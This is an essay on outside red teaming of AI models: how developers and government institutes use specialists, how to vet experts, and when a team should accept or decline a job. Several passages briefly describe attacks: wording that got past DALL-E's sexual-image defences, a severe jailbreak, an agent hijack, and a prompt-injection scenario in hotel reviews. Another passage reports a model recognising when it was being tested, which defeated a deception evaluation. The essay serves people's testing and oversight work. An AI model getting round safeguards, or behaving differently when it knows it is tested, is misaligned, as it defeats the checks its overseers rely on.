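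### When the developer has the last word

OpenAI has used outside red teamers since it launched DALL-E 2, an image generator, in 2022, and later put out an open call for domain experts to join a standing network. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company ran this work. OpenAI's staff generally chose the first areas to test, because they had seen early results and knew which abilities to expect. The outside experts could then refine or widen those areas. Priorities included the natural sciences and cybersecurity for GPT-4, and misleading images and bias for DALL-E 3.

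The outsiders tested the models and recorded their findings, often rating how serious each one was. OpenAI then decided which findings its policies covered, whether the model had broken those policies, and whether new ones were needed. The company published selected details in system cards, the documents that accompany a model's release.

Outside testers did change the products. Some found a class of indirect descriptions that got past DALL-E's defences against sexual images, and OpenAI strengthened the defences before release. But Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that testers and the company may disagree about what is acceptable, and they describe no way for an expert to appeal. They also list independent assessment as a benefit of outside red teaming, though experts who control neither the policies nor the publication are independent only in a limited sense.

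Developers have since given some outsiders deeper access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company let both government institutes test its systems at various stages of development. According to CyberScoop, one jailbreak was so severe that Anthropic restructured its entire safeguard system instead of patching it. Government testers also found a way to attack an OpenAI agent. According to a Reuters factbox by Rozen, an attacker could have taken remote control of the computers the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. Anthropic concluded that deeper access can lead to more sophisticated findings.

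### When the specialist's knowledge is secret

Anthropic wanted to know whether Claude would give dangerous help with nuclear weapons, but a private company can't see much of the information needed to judge the answers. In April 2024 it began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA's experts tested Claude themselves. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed nobody had used such an advanced model in a top secret environment before.

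After a year of this testing, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might concern building a weapon rather than, say, nuclear medicine. The agency prepared the list at a secrecy level that let Anthropic's staff see it. Anthropic used it to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations as concerning or harmless.

The two sides then had to test the classifier without sharing NNSA's secret information or Anthropic's user chats with each other. Anthropic generated artificial prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, and NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly. A hospital could similarly give outside testers invented patient records.

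The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones and was right 96.2% of the time overall. Those figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were concerning, so only about 80 of the 300 were harmless. With no false alarms in 80 prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 4%. On real traffic, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. NNSA had the expertise to judge the prompts it received, but that expertise couldn't make them resemble what people actually type.

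Anthropic published the classifier's results but not what NNSA's red team found. This secrecy is probably unavoidable, but it means outsiders can't check how good the testing was.

Politics can also disrupt such a partnership. In early 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over its military uses. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reports that the Energy Department then began reviewing all its contracts with the company and uses of the technology. A developer that depends on one agency for a skill should plan for losing that skill.

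CAISI offers government expertise to several developers. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, and specialists from across government can take part in the testing, including in classified settings. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

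The agreements follow instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI plan, so government priorities influence which questions CAISI asks. The developers contribute too. In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, Microsoft describes plans to develop methods and datasets with CAISI and promises to share what it learns.

So far the public has seen few of the results. In June 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. UK AISI has published a joint assessment with CAISI that found Kimi K3 less capable at hacking than the leading closed US models. But Kimi K3 is Chinese, so the public learns nothing from the assessment about the models that the May agreements cover. The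 White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September.

CAISI's independence is also now in doubt. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the centre, now renamed and abbreviated to CAISSI, have been reporting informally to a White House office. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that the centre's duties, including the voluntary agreements, have no firm basis in law. The centre may well have the best access and knowledge of any outside tester, but a developer's customers can't easily tell how it reached its verdict or who influenced the result.

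### Funding specialists without directing them

Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance, announced in July 2026, combines two different arrangements. In one, Microsoft funds 18 university labs on six continents without conditions. NYU reports that its Alignment Research Group received $25,000 for its ongoing research on language models.

Because the gifts are unrestricted, the labs can choose their own questions and publish what they like. That protects their independence, but it also means a lab that accepts a gift doesn't have to test any particular product for Microsoft. The gifts may increase the number of capable researchers in a few years without providing the skills a red team lacks for a job next month.

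The other arrangement could fill such a gap. Microsoft is building a network of specialists who will join its red team on work that needs knowledge of a particular language, culture or technical field. When it announced the network, it hadn't explained who would settle disagreements between these specialists and its own staff.

| Arrangement | Who chose the questions | Who tested | Who judged the results | What became public |
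|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's outside red teamers | OpenAI at first, then the experts too | Outside experts | Experts rated their findings and OpenAI applied its policies | Selected details in system cards |
| Anthropic and NNSA | Both agreed on the subject, and NNSA supplied the warning signs | NNSA tested Claude, and Anthropic tested the classifier | NNSA | The classifier's results |
| CAISI's May 2026 agreements | CAISI, under government direction | CAISI and other government specialists | CAISI | The number of evaluations, but few results |
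| Microsoft's university gifts | The labs | The labs | The labs | Whatever the labs publish |

### What red teams can learn from auditors

Financial auditors regularly depend on experts whose work they couldn't do themselves. To audit an oil company, for example, they may need a geologist to estimate how much oil is in the ground. International Standard on Auditing 620 (ISA 620) sets out how to use such an expert and leaves the auditor solely responsible for the audit opinion.

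The auditor must evaluate the expert's competence, capability and objectivity. Capability means being able to use the competence on this job, so a skilled expert with too little time may not qualify. The auditor also has to understand the field well enough to set the scope of the work and evaluate the result. Evaluating the result includes checking whether the expert's assumptions and methods are reasonable, whether important data are complete and accurate, and whether the conclusions fit the other evidence. If the work isn't good enough, the auditor must get more work done or find other evidence.

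A red team can follow much the same process, starting with an exact description of the gap. "We need someone to judge 400 answers about children's medicines, in English and Spanish, within two weeks" is better than "We need a doctor", which is too vague for candidates to tell whether they can do the work and say so if they can't. Writing the description may also help the team realize that it needs two people.

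The guidance to ISA 620 warns that an actuary who specialises in property insurance may know little about pensions. Similarly, a heart surgeon may be a poor judge of advice about a baby's fever. To check an expert's independence, the team should ask about payments, shares, job applications and earlier work on the product. A pharmacist who helped the hospital write its assistant's advice on medicines can explain that advice but shouldn't grade it. Ahmad and colleagues add that early access to a model can also create a conflict of interest, because it may give outside testers an unfair advantage in their own research or business.

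The written agreement should state which version of the model the specialist will test, which records they can see, and what they may publish and when. Testing an early version can show what the model does without safeguards, but the results may not apply to the finished product. The agreement should also cover what happens if the specialist finds a serious danger and the client wants to keep it secret.

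The trouble with the AI therapy company's questionnaires suggests that testers and the experts who join them each need some training in the other's subject before testing starts. A nurse joining a red team should learn the basics of sampling and record-keeping, and the testers should learn what a nurse would ask a patient before giving advice. OpenAI gave its outside testers instructions about the model and its safeguards. Some of its tools also displayed several answers side by side, which lets a newcomer quickly see how much they vary.

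Disputes are easier to settle if the team agrees in advance that the specialist decides the clinical question of whether an answer could injure a patient, and the hospital decides whether to accept that risk. If the hospital can overrule the specialist on the clinical question, readers of the red team's report can't tell whether a finding was left out because it was wrong or because it was inconvenient.

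A red-team report should name the specialist and describe what they examined, because readers need to know who judged the medical answers. The lead team should still take responsibility for choosing that person and for the report as a whole. Naming the specialist departs from ISA 620, under which an auditor who approves a company's accounts without reservation normally can't mention the expert unless the law requires it, because readers might think the auditor was sharing the responsibility. The US engineers' code takes nearly the opposite approach and lets each specialist sign a separate part.

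### How to check someone whose work you can't judge

A team without a pharmacist will struggle to tell whether an outside pharmacist is competent or only confident. Under ISA 620, auditors must learn enough about an expert's field to evaluate the expert's work, but they may still miss a subtle mistake. A team can reduce this problem by combining checks that are likely to fail in different ways.

The quickest way to check an outside expert's credentials is to ask a professional body. A public register can confirm that a pharmacist has a current licence and may show any disciplinary action against her. This exposes impostors but reveals little about her skill in a narrow subject. Nobody licenses experts in teenage slang or the customs of a small religious community, so the team could ask several people from the relevant group whom they would trust.

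A reference is useful only if the referee can judge the work. A chief pharmacist who has corrected the candidate's mistakes knows more about her competence than someone at a technology company who liked her report. The team could ask the referee about a time when the candidate was wrong and how she reacted.

A blind trial with planted errors gives more direct evidence of a candidate's skill. The team can't write the answer key itself, so it needs either another specialist to write one or published cases with well-established answers. The trial should also include a few questions from outside the candidate's field, to see whether she admits that she can't judge them.

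Short trials are unreliable. Suppose the pass mark is 80% and a guesser has an even chance of getting each answer right. A guesser will pass a trial of 10 answers about 5% of the time, so if five apply, the chance that at least one passes is about 25%. With 20 answers, the chance that at least one of the five passes falls to about 3%. Mediocre candidates are harder to exclude, since someone who is right 70% of the time still passes the 20-answer trial about 24% of the time.

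The team can also pay a second specialist to judge some of the same answers independently. In an invented example, good specialists are right 90% of the time, weak ones are right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 50 yes-or-no judgements, two good specialists would agree on about 41, a good and a weak one on about 29, and two weak ones on about 26. If agreement was low, the team would know that something was wrong but not which specialist was at fault.

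Two specialists with the same training may make the same mistakes, so their agreement can mislead a red team. Competent specialists may also disagree because the question is hard, as the clinicians who rated Nigerian health workers' answers often did. When specialists disagree, it helps to have them explain their reasoning to each other in front of the testers. A tester without medical training may not know the right dose but can check whether the guideline a specialist cites supports the claim.

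Testers can check some of a specialist's finished work without specialist knowledge. They can find out whether she read every answer, repeat any calculations, and slip in duplicate answers to see whether she judges them the same way twice. These checks are especially useful when the knowledge is secret. Anthropic couldn't have written a trial for NNSA's weapons experts, but a developer in its position could include repeated prompts and look for inconsistent labels.

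Bringing in specialists is likely to get harder. Ahmad and colleagues expect that people will need to know more to judge the answers of more capable models, so fewer specialists will qualify and even fewer people will be able to check their work.

### Specialists added for show

A team can also find an excellent specialist and give her nothing important to do. She might join after the testers have written every prompt, see only the answers they have chosen and have no say in the report. Her name makes the work look more reliable, although the team would have reached the same conclusions without her.

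In the earlier invented example, lay testers recognised only 10 of the 30 harmful answers they provoked. If a nurse reviews only the answers they flagged, she can remove false alarms, but she won't see the other 20 harmful answers. To catch any of those, she also has to read a sample of the answers the testers accepted.

A specialist with a real role can add tests, write or approve the findings in her field, and have her disagreement included in the report. She should also be able to withdraw her name from it. The client can ask which tests she added and which judgements she changed. If she added and changed none, she may have agreed with everything the team did, but the client should ask her directly.

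Some teams make the opposite mistake and accept whatever the specialist tells them. If a respected doctor reads 20 answers and calls the hospital's assistant safe, she may have judged all 20 correctly, but the true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as 14%. The team's statistician should be free to tell her so.

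## When should a red team accept, narrow or decline a job?

Outside specialists can fill many of a team's gaps, but sometimes nobody suitable is free before the deadline, or the team can't tell whether a specialist is competent. The team then has to accept the job anyway, narrow it, share it, postpone it or decline it. Professional codes mostly leave this choice to the team's judgement. A team that answers the same questions for every job, in writing and before anyone agrees a price, will find it harder to talk itself into work it can't do.

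### Six questions, in order

1. What will the client conclude from the report? A client may order "a few tests of the chatbot" and then tell its board that the chatbot is safe. The team should ask who will read the report and what they will decide, then write out the sentence the client hopes to be able to say. If no test could support that sentence, the team should offer a more modest one, and decline if the client won't accept it.
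2. Which skills does that conclusion need? "Safe for patients" takes clinical judgement, while "outsiders can't easily read patients' records" takes a security tester. The team should work this out from the sentence and ignore, for now, who happens to be free.
3. Which of those skills are missing, and can the team learn them or bring them in before the deadline? If a specialist is available, the team can share the job. If it only needs more time, it should postpone. Otherwise it should leave out the part it can't do, or decline if the client's conclusion depends on that part.
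4. Could the team recognise its own failure? The team should imagine that it has missed a serious flaw and ask what would have revealed the mistake. If nobody can think of anything, the team shouldn't report on that part of the product.
5. Is the test lawful, and can the team contain it? The team can narrow a job by testing a copy instead of the live system, or postpone it until it has permission and a sandbox that works. If neither is possible, it should decline.
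6. Will the client accept a limits statement? This is the part of the report that sets out what the team didn't test and wasn't qualified to judge. If the client wants it removed, the team should decline, however skilled it is.

Whether a test is lawful often depends on details that the team settles only once it knows what the client wants to conclude. Testing a copy of a booking system, for example, may need permission from fewer people than testing the live one. That is a reason to leave the legal check until later, although there is also a case for doing it first, since an illegal test can't go ahead no matter who runs it. The exact order matters less than finishing the list before testing starts.

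### A job to accept

Suppose a travel company asks a security firm to test a web application that includes an AI assistant, which reads hotel reviews and can change customers' bookings. The company wants to know whether someone could hide instructions in a review to make the assistant cancel a booking or leak personal data.

The firm has tested web applications for years, and its staff have recent practice with prompt injection. They can tell from the bookings and network records whether an attack worked. A colleague can plant a few weaknesses in a copy to check that the staff aren't missing attacks. The company agrees to the test in writing and supplies a copy with invented customers. The firm also checks that the model's supplier allows this kind of testing.

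The firm should accept the job, with one change. The company would like the report to describe the assistant as "secure against prompt injection", but none of the models in CAISI's contest was secure against it. The firm should instead offer to report which attacks worked, how often, and how much damage they could do. The company can then decide whether the assistant should be able to cancel bookings without asking the customer.

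### A job to share or narrow

A team of security testers with no clinicians or Spanish speakers has four weeks to test the hospital assistant. The hospital's board will use the team's report to decide whether patients can start using the assistant.

The board's decision depends on two skills the team lacks, medical knowledge and Spanish. The team can't learn either in four weeks, but a bilingual nurse could supply much of both, and a pharmacist could judge the answers about medicines. If the nurse and pharmacist can start in the first week, the team should share the job with them and give them a real say in the tests and the report. If they aren't free until next month, the hospital should postpone the launch or begin with the functions that the team can test.

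If the team can't find anyone qualified to check the medical advice, it can narrow the job to security and bookings. This works only if readers won't easily mistake the report for a broader assessment. The title "Safety assessment of the patient assistant" will mislead people even if a note on page 14 says that nobody checked the medical advice. "Security test of booking and record access, in English" is a better title.

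The language gap also affects the security work. An attacker could write in Spanish, and a team that tests only in English won't know whether the assistant's defences are weaker in that language. The team must therefore report that even the narrower job leaves attacks in Spanish untested. If the board plans to approve the whole assistant based on the security test, the team should decline.

### A job to decline

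A model developer is pleased with the security firm's work and asks it to judge whether a new model would help someone make a biological weapon. If the firm finds no danger, the developer will release the model.

The firm knows how to get a model past its refusals, so it could probably obtain detailed answers, but it couldn't judge them. An answer might be useless because it leaves out a step that every virologist knows, or dangerous because it solves a problem that usually stops beginners. The firm would also need to know what a person could already find without the model, which takes another kind of specialist knowledge.

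The firm should decline to lead the job, because hiring one virologist would not be enough. The firm would have trouble choosing her or noticing her mistakes, and it has no experience deciding who may see dangerous biological material.

The firm could still join a team led by specialists. They would choose the questions and judge the answers, and the firm would work on elicitation and on storing the results securely. It might also accept the much narrower job of measuring how often the model refuses a set of questions that specialists have written. The firm could then report a refusal rate without claiming to know how dangerous the model's other answers were.

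### When is a weak test worse than no test?

Whether an imperfect test is better for the hospital than no test depends on what the hospital would do without one.

Take the earlier invented example, in which 30% of products have a serious flaw, and add some costs. Launching with the flaw costs 100, and fixing it before launch costs 5. The client launches if the report is clean. If a test finds a share *d* of such flaws, the expected cost, meaning the average over many similar launches, is:

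0.3 × [5*d* + 100(1 − *d*)] = 30 − 28.5*d*

The expected cost is 24.3 with a weak test that finds 20% of flaws and 7.2 with a strong test that finds 80%. Neither figure includes the price of the test.

Without a test, a cautious client might run a pilot in which a few patients use the assistant and nurses check every answer. The pilot costs 5, plus another 10 if the flaw exists, so its expected cost is 8. A less cautious client would launch without a pilot, at an expected cost of 30.

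| What the client does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Launches without a test or a pilot | 30 |
| Orders a weak test and launches if the report is clean | 24.3 |
| Runs a pilot without a test | 8 |
| Orders a weak test and runs a pilot if the report is clean | 7.4 |
| Orders a strong test and launches if the report is clean | 7.2 |
| Orders a strong test and runs a pilot if the report is clean | 5.6 |

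The weak test leaves the careless client 5.7 better off. It leaves the cautious client 16.3 worse off if a clean report persuades that client to skip the pilot. If a team doesn't know which kind of client it has, the weak test does more harm than good on average when the chance that the client would otherwise run a pilot is above about 26%.

This can hold even if the pilot misses some flaws. In the example, the pilot always reveals the flaw, but a small pilot could easily miss a dangerous answer that appears once in a thousand conversations. If the pilot missed half of all flaws, and each missed flaw cost 100, its expected cost would rise to 21.5, which is still less than 24.3.

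A test used alone would have to find more than about 77% of flaws to beat the perfect pilot, and few teams could show that they find that many. The client is better off running the pilot even after a clean report from the strong team, because that team still misses some flaws.

With the same weak test, the client's cost is therefore 7.4 if it keeps the pilot and 24.3 if it drops it. A limits statement that persuades the client to keep the pilot saves far more than the 0.6 saved by adding the weak test to a pilot.

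### What to put in a limits statement

Here is a short model for the hospital job, after the team has narrowed it to security and bookings:

> Between 9 and 20 November 2026, we tested the booking and record-access functions of the hospital's assistant, version 2.3, on a copy with invented patients. All our tests were in English. None of our 300 independent attempts to obtain another patient's record succeeded, but the true success rate for attacks like ours could still be about 1%. We did not test medical advice, summaries of records or anything in Spanish, and nobody on our team is qualified to judge them. This report is not evidence that they are safe. Our results may no longer hold if the hospital changes the model, its instructions or its tools. Anyone who quotes our findings should include this statement.

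The statement belongs on the first page, because a board may read nothing else, and it has to be specific. "No test can find every flaw" applies to every report, so it gives the hospital no reason to keep its nurses checking the answers. A list of 60 exclusions is not much better, because it protects the team from complaints but makes the two that matter hard to find.

A public example is *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026), an outside review of Anthropic's argument that one of its models was very unlikely to have hidden, dangerous goals. The review lists the evidence behind it and notes that Anthropic's report doesn't aim to cover other harms from advanced AI. This makes clear that a favourable verdict on sabotage would not cover, say, biological weapons.

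A client may ignore even a good statement. The team can reduce that risk by requiring in the contract that the client not publish the findings without the statement, and by presenting the findings to the board in person. A client who refuses both has probably already decided how to use the report.

### When the test itself could be a crime

A client can usually make a penetration test lawful by agreeing to it, because the offence is getting into a computer without permission. The client's agreement doesn't make the test lawful if the output itself is illegal. Child sexual abuse material is the clearest case. To find out whether an image generator will produce it, a tester may have to create it, and in the UK creating it is a crime even if the image is entirely synthetic.

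The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) acknowledged that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they tested for this material, for extreme pornography or for intimate images made without the person's consent. Developers therefore could not check whether their safeguards worked.

In November 2025 the government proposed a defence for authorised testers. The minister responsible explained that an earlier version of the bill covered only tests for child sexual abuse material (Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*). The new version also covers tests for other abuse material, such as advice on grooming, and for extreme pornography and intimate images.

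The defence is now in section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which has been in force since 29 June 2026. It protects only people whom the Secretary of State has authorised, and ministers must first make regulations under what the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet calls a "delegated power". A British red team should postpone or decline any test that could produce such material until it has confirmed that the regulations exist and that it has been authorised.

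Authorisation will come with conditions. In a House of Lords debate, a minister promised "strict mandatory operational safeguards" and a vote in Parliament on the regulations, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). Ministers can charge fees, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and make breaking its conditions an offence punishable by a fine. The Act sets no qualifications for testers, so any requirement for expertise will have to come from the regulations or the conditions. The defence covers only a list of obscenity, abuse and image offences, so a team couldn't use it to defend breaking into someone's computer during the same job.

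In the United States, testers have less legal protection. Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, reported that federal law gave them none and that synthetic abuse material was generally illegal. Arkansas has an exception for adversarial testing, but it doesn't protect anyone from federal prosecution.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, told Mithani that Congress should pass a narrow exemption. The Justice Department could also promise not to prosecute, as it did in 2022 for good-faith security research, though a later administration could withdraw the promise. Offenders might pose as safety testers, so Pfefferkorn proposes protecting only people a company employs or has under contract, which would leave out independent researchers.

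The position doesn't seem to have changed much since. In January 2026 Pfefferkorn made the case again in The New York Times, after people had used xAI's Grok chatbot to undress others in photographs. *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, a response to her article, agrees that the law needs to change but doubts that xAI is much interested in making its model safer. That is a fair caution, because an exemption would remove one deterrent to testing but wouldn't motivate any company to test.

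In April, OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) asked states and federal policymakers to protect good-faith red teaming. OpenAI would benefit from such a law, but the request also suggests that even a large company with many lawyers considers the legal risk serious. In July, Senator Mark Warner announced the SAFE AI Act, which would set up a testing process led by the US standards agency, NIST (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). A red team can't rely on a bill, and an official testing process wouldn't by itself protect private testers.

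A team can still do some lawful work. Thorn, a non-profit that develops technology against child sexual abuse, reasons that a model able to produce both images of children and images of naked adults can combine them. A team could therefore warn a client about the risk without trying to produce anything illegal. But a developer's promise that it filtered the training data is weak evidence of safety. Elissa Redmiles of Georgetown University told Mithani about a harmless version of the problem, in which researchers filtered out about 94% of the training data for a concept such as children, and the model could still produce a child wearing glasses.

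Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI* advises testers to imitate real offenders while staying within the law. For images, they often can't do both. If they did not attempt to produce illegal images, the limits statement should say so, rather than report only that the model produced none.

### Pressure to accept

A firm gets its fee soon after the job, while the harm from a missed flaw comes later and mostly falls on other people. Suppose the security firm would earn $60,000 from the biological weapons job and thinks there is a 5% chance that someone will trace a missed danger back to its report, which would cost it $500,000. Its expected loss is $25,000, so the job looks profitable even if the report is worthless.

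Firms also justify accepting jobs by saying that the client would otherwise hire someone worse. This is sometimes true, and it can matter. In the earlier example, if a careless client replaced a team that finds 20% of flaws with one that finds 10%, the expected cost would rise from 24.3 to about 27.2. But the firm rarely knows whom the client would hire, and it has a financial reason to assume the replacement would be worse. A clear refusal may also change the client's plans, for example by prompting a developer to find a virologist after hearing that the job needs one.

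Whoever decides whether the team is competent to do a job should not earn a commission on the sale. A firm can also review its decisions once a year. If it accepted all of its last 50 enquiries without changing the scope of any, every job may have suited the team, but more likely nobody is properly checking whether the team is competent.

Declining a job is harder for an employee than for a firm, because the employee may lose a salary, and perhaps a visa that depends on the job, rather than a single fee. The interns and junior testers whom Ren and colleagues described lacked the standing to refuse work from senior engineers. An in-house team also can't send its only client to another red team.

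An employee who can't refuse the work may still be able to refuse to sign the conclusion. A tester could write, "I ran these 200 prompts and recorded the answers. I am not qualified to judge whether the medical advice is safe." A manager will find this factual statement harder to object to than a general complaint about the project. The tester should send a note of this limit before the work starts and keep a copy where company rules allow.

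That still puts too much on the person with the least power. The employer should name someone outside the project who can stop or narrow a test, and should let testers go to that person without asking their manager. It also shouldn't count "I can't judge this" against testers in performance reviews. A written right to refuse won't help much if only testers who always say yes get promoted.

### Withdrawing partway through

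Sometimes a red team should leave a job that it was right to accept. A nurse on the team may fall ill, or the client may replace the model a week before the deadline. The client may also add medical advice to the scope of a security test, or ask the team to delete its most serious finding.

The team should go back to the six questions whenever something like this happens. Often it can narrow the job or ask for more time. If the nurse leaves after judging 150 of 400 answers, the team can report on those 150 and list the rest as unjudged, as long as she didn't start with the easiest ones. If the client insists on deleting the finding, the team should withdraw, because the report would lead readers to a conclusion the team knows is false.

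To avoid causing harm when it quits a job partway through, a red team should first clean up as it would after any test and tell the client about every serious flaw it has found. It should also give the client a short written account of what it did and didn't finish. A client who hears only that the team has "completed its involvement" may present the unfinished work as a clean report.

These decisions are easier if the contract covers them. It can list the events that allow the team to leave and state how much the client then pays. It should forbid the client from using the team's name on partial results without the statement of their limits. It also needs to settle what happens if the team finds a danger to outsiders and the client won't act, because a confidentiality clause with no exceptions could prevent the team from warning them. A team should ask a lawyer about this before signing,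 since it will have little bargaining power afterward.

### How to refuse usefully

If a team only says no, the client is left with the same problem and less time to solve it. A team that declines a job should explain which skill it lacks, say which parts of the job it could do, and suggest more than one specialist who might do the rest. For child safety, it could mention Thorn (2026), which offers red teaming as a service. The team should also suggest what the client can do in the meantime, such as run a pilot or delay the riskiest function.

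A red team that declines a job should do so quickly, so that the client has time to arrange the test another way. If the hospital plans to launch in six weeks and needs four weeks to find a bilingual nurse, a refusal in the first week leaves two weeks for testing, but a refusal in the third week leaves none. The hospital will then be tempted to launch without the test or hire whoever is free.

Few refusals or withdrawals by AI evaluators are public, but Thorn's case comes close. Mithani reports that Thorn's staff would do more red teaming themselves, but hold back because they don't know which parts are legally risky. Thorn has plenty of expertise, so a lack of competence isn't the reason.

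In the other case, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour, ran preliminary tests on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and found no serious misalignment, according to gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* (2026). But *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* reports that Apollo couldn't produce meaningful results because the model recognised too often that it was being tested. The article criticises Anthropic for treating this as a minor detail rather than a serious warning.

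Apollo took the job but reached no verdict, which is different from declining it. Still, Apollo could easily have published only "no serious misalignment found." Anyone deciding how far to trust the model needed to know that the tests couldn't settle the question, so the complaint about the footnote is reasonable.

There seems to be no public case of a red team turning down a job because it lacked the skills, but such refusals may still happen. A refusal produces no report, confidentiality agreements may cover even the first conversation, and firms have little commercial reason to advertise what they can't do. A client can learn some of this by asking a supplier which job it last declined or narrowed, and why. A good supplier should be able to answer without naming the other client.
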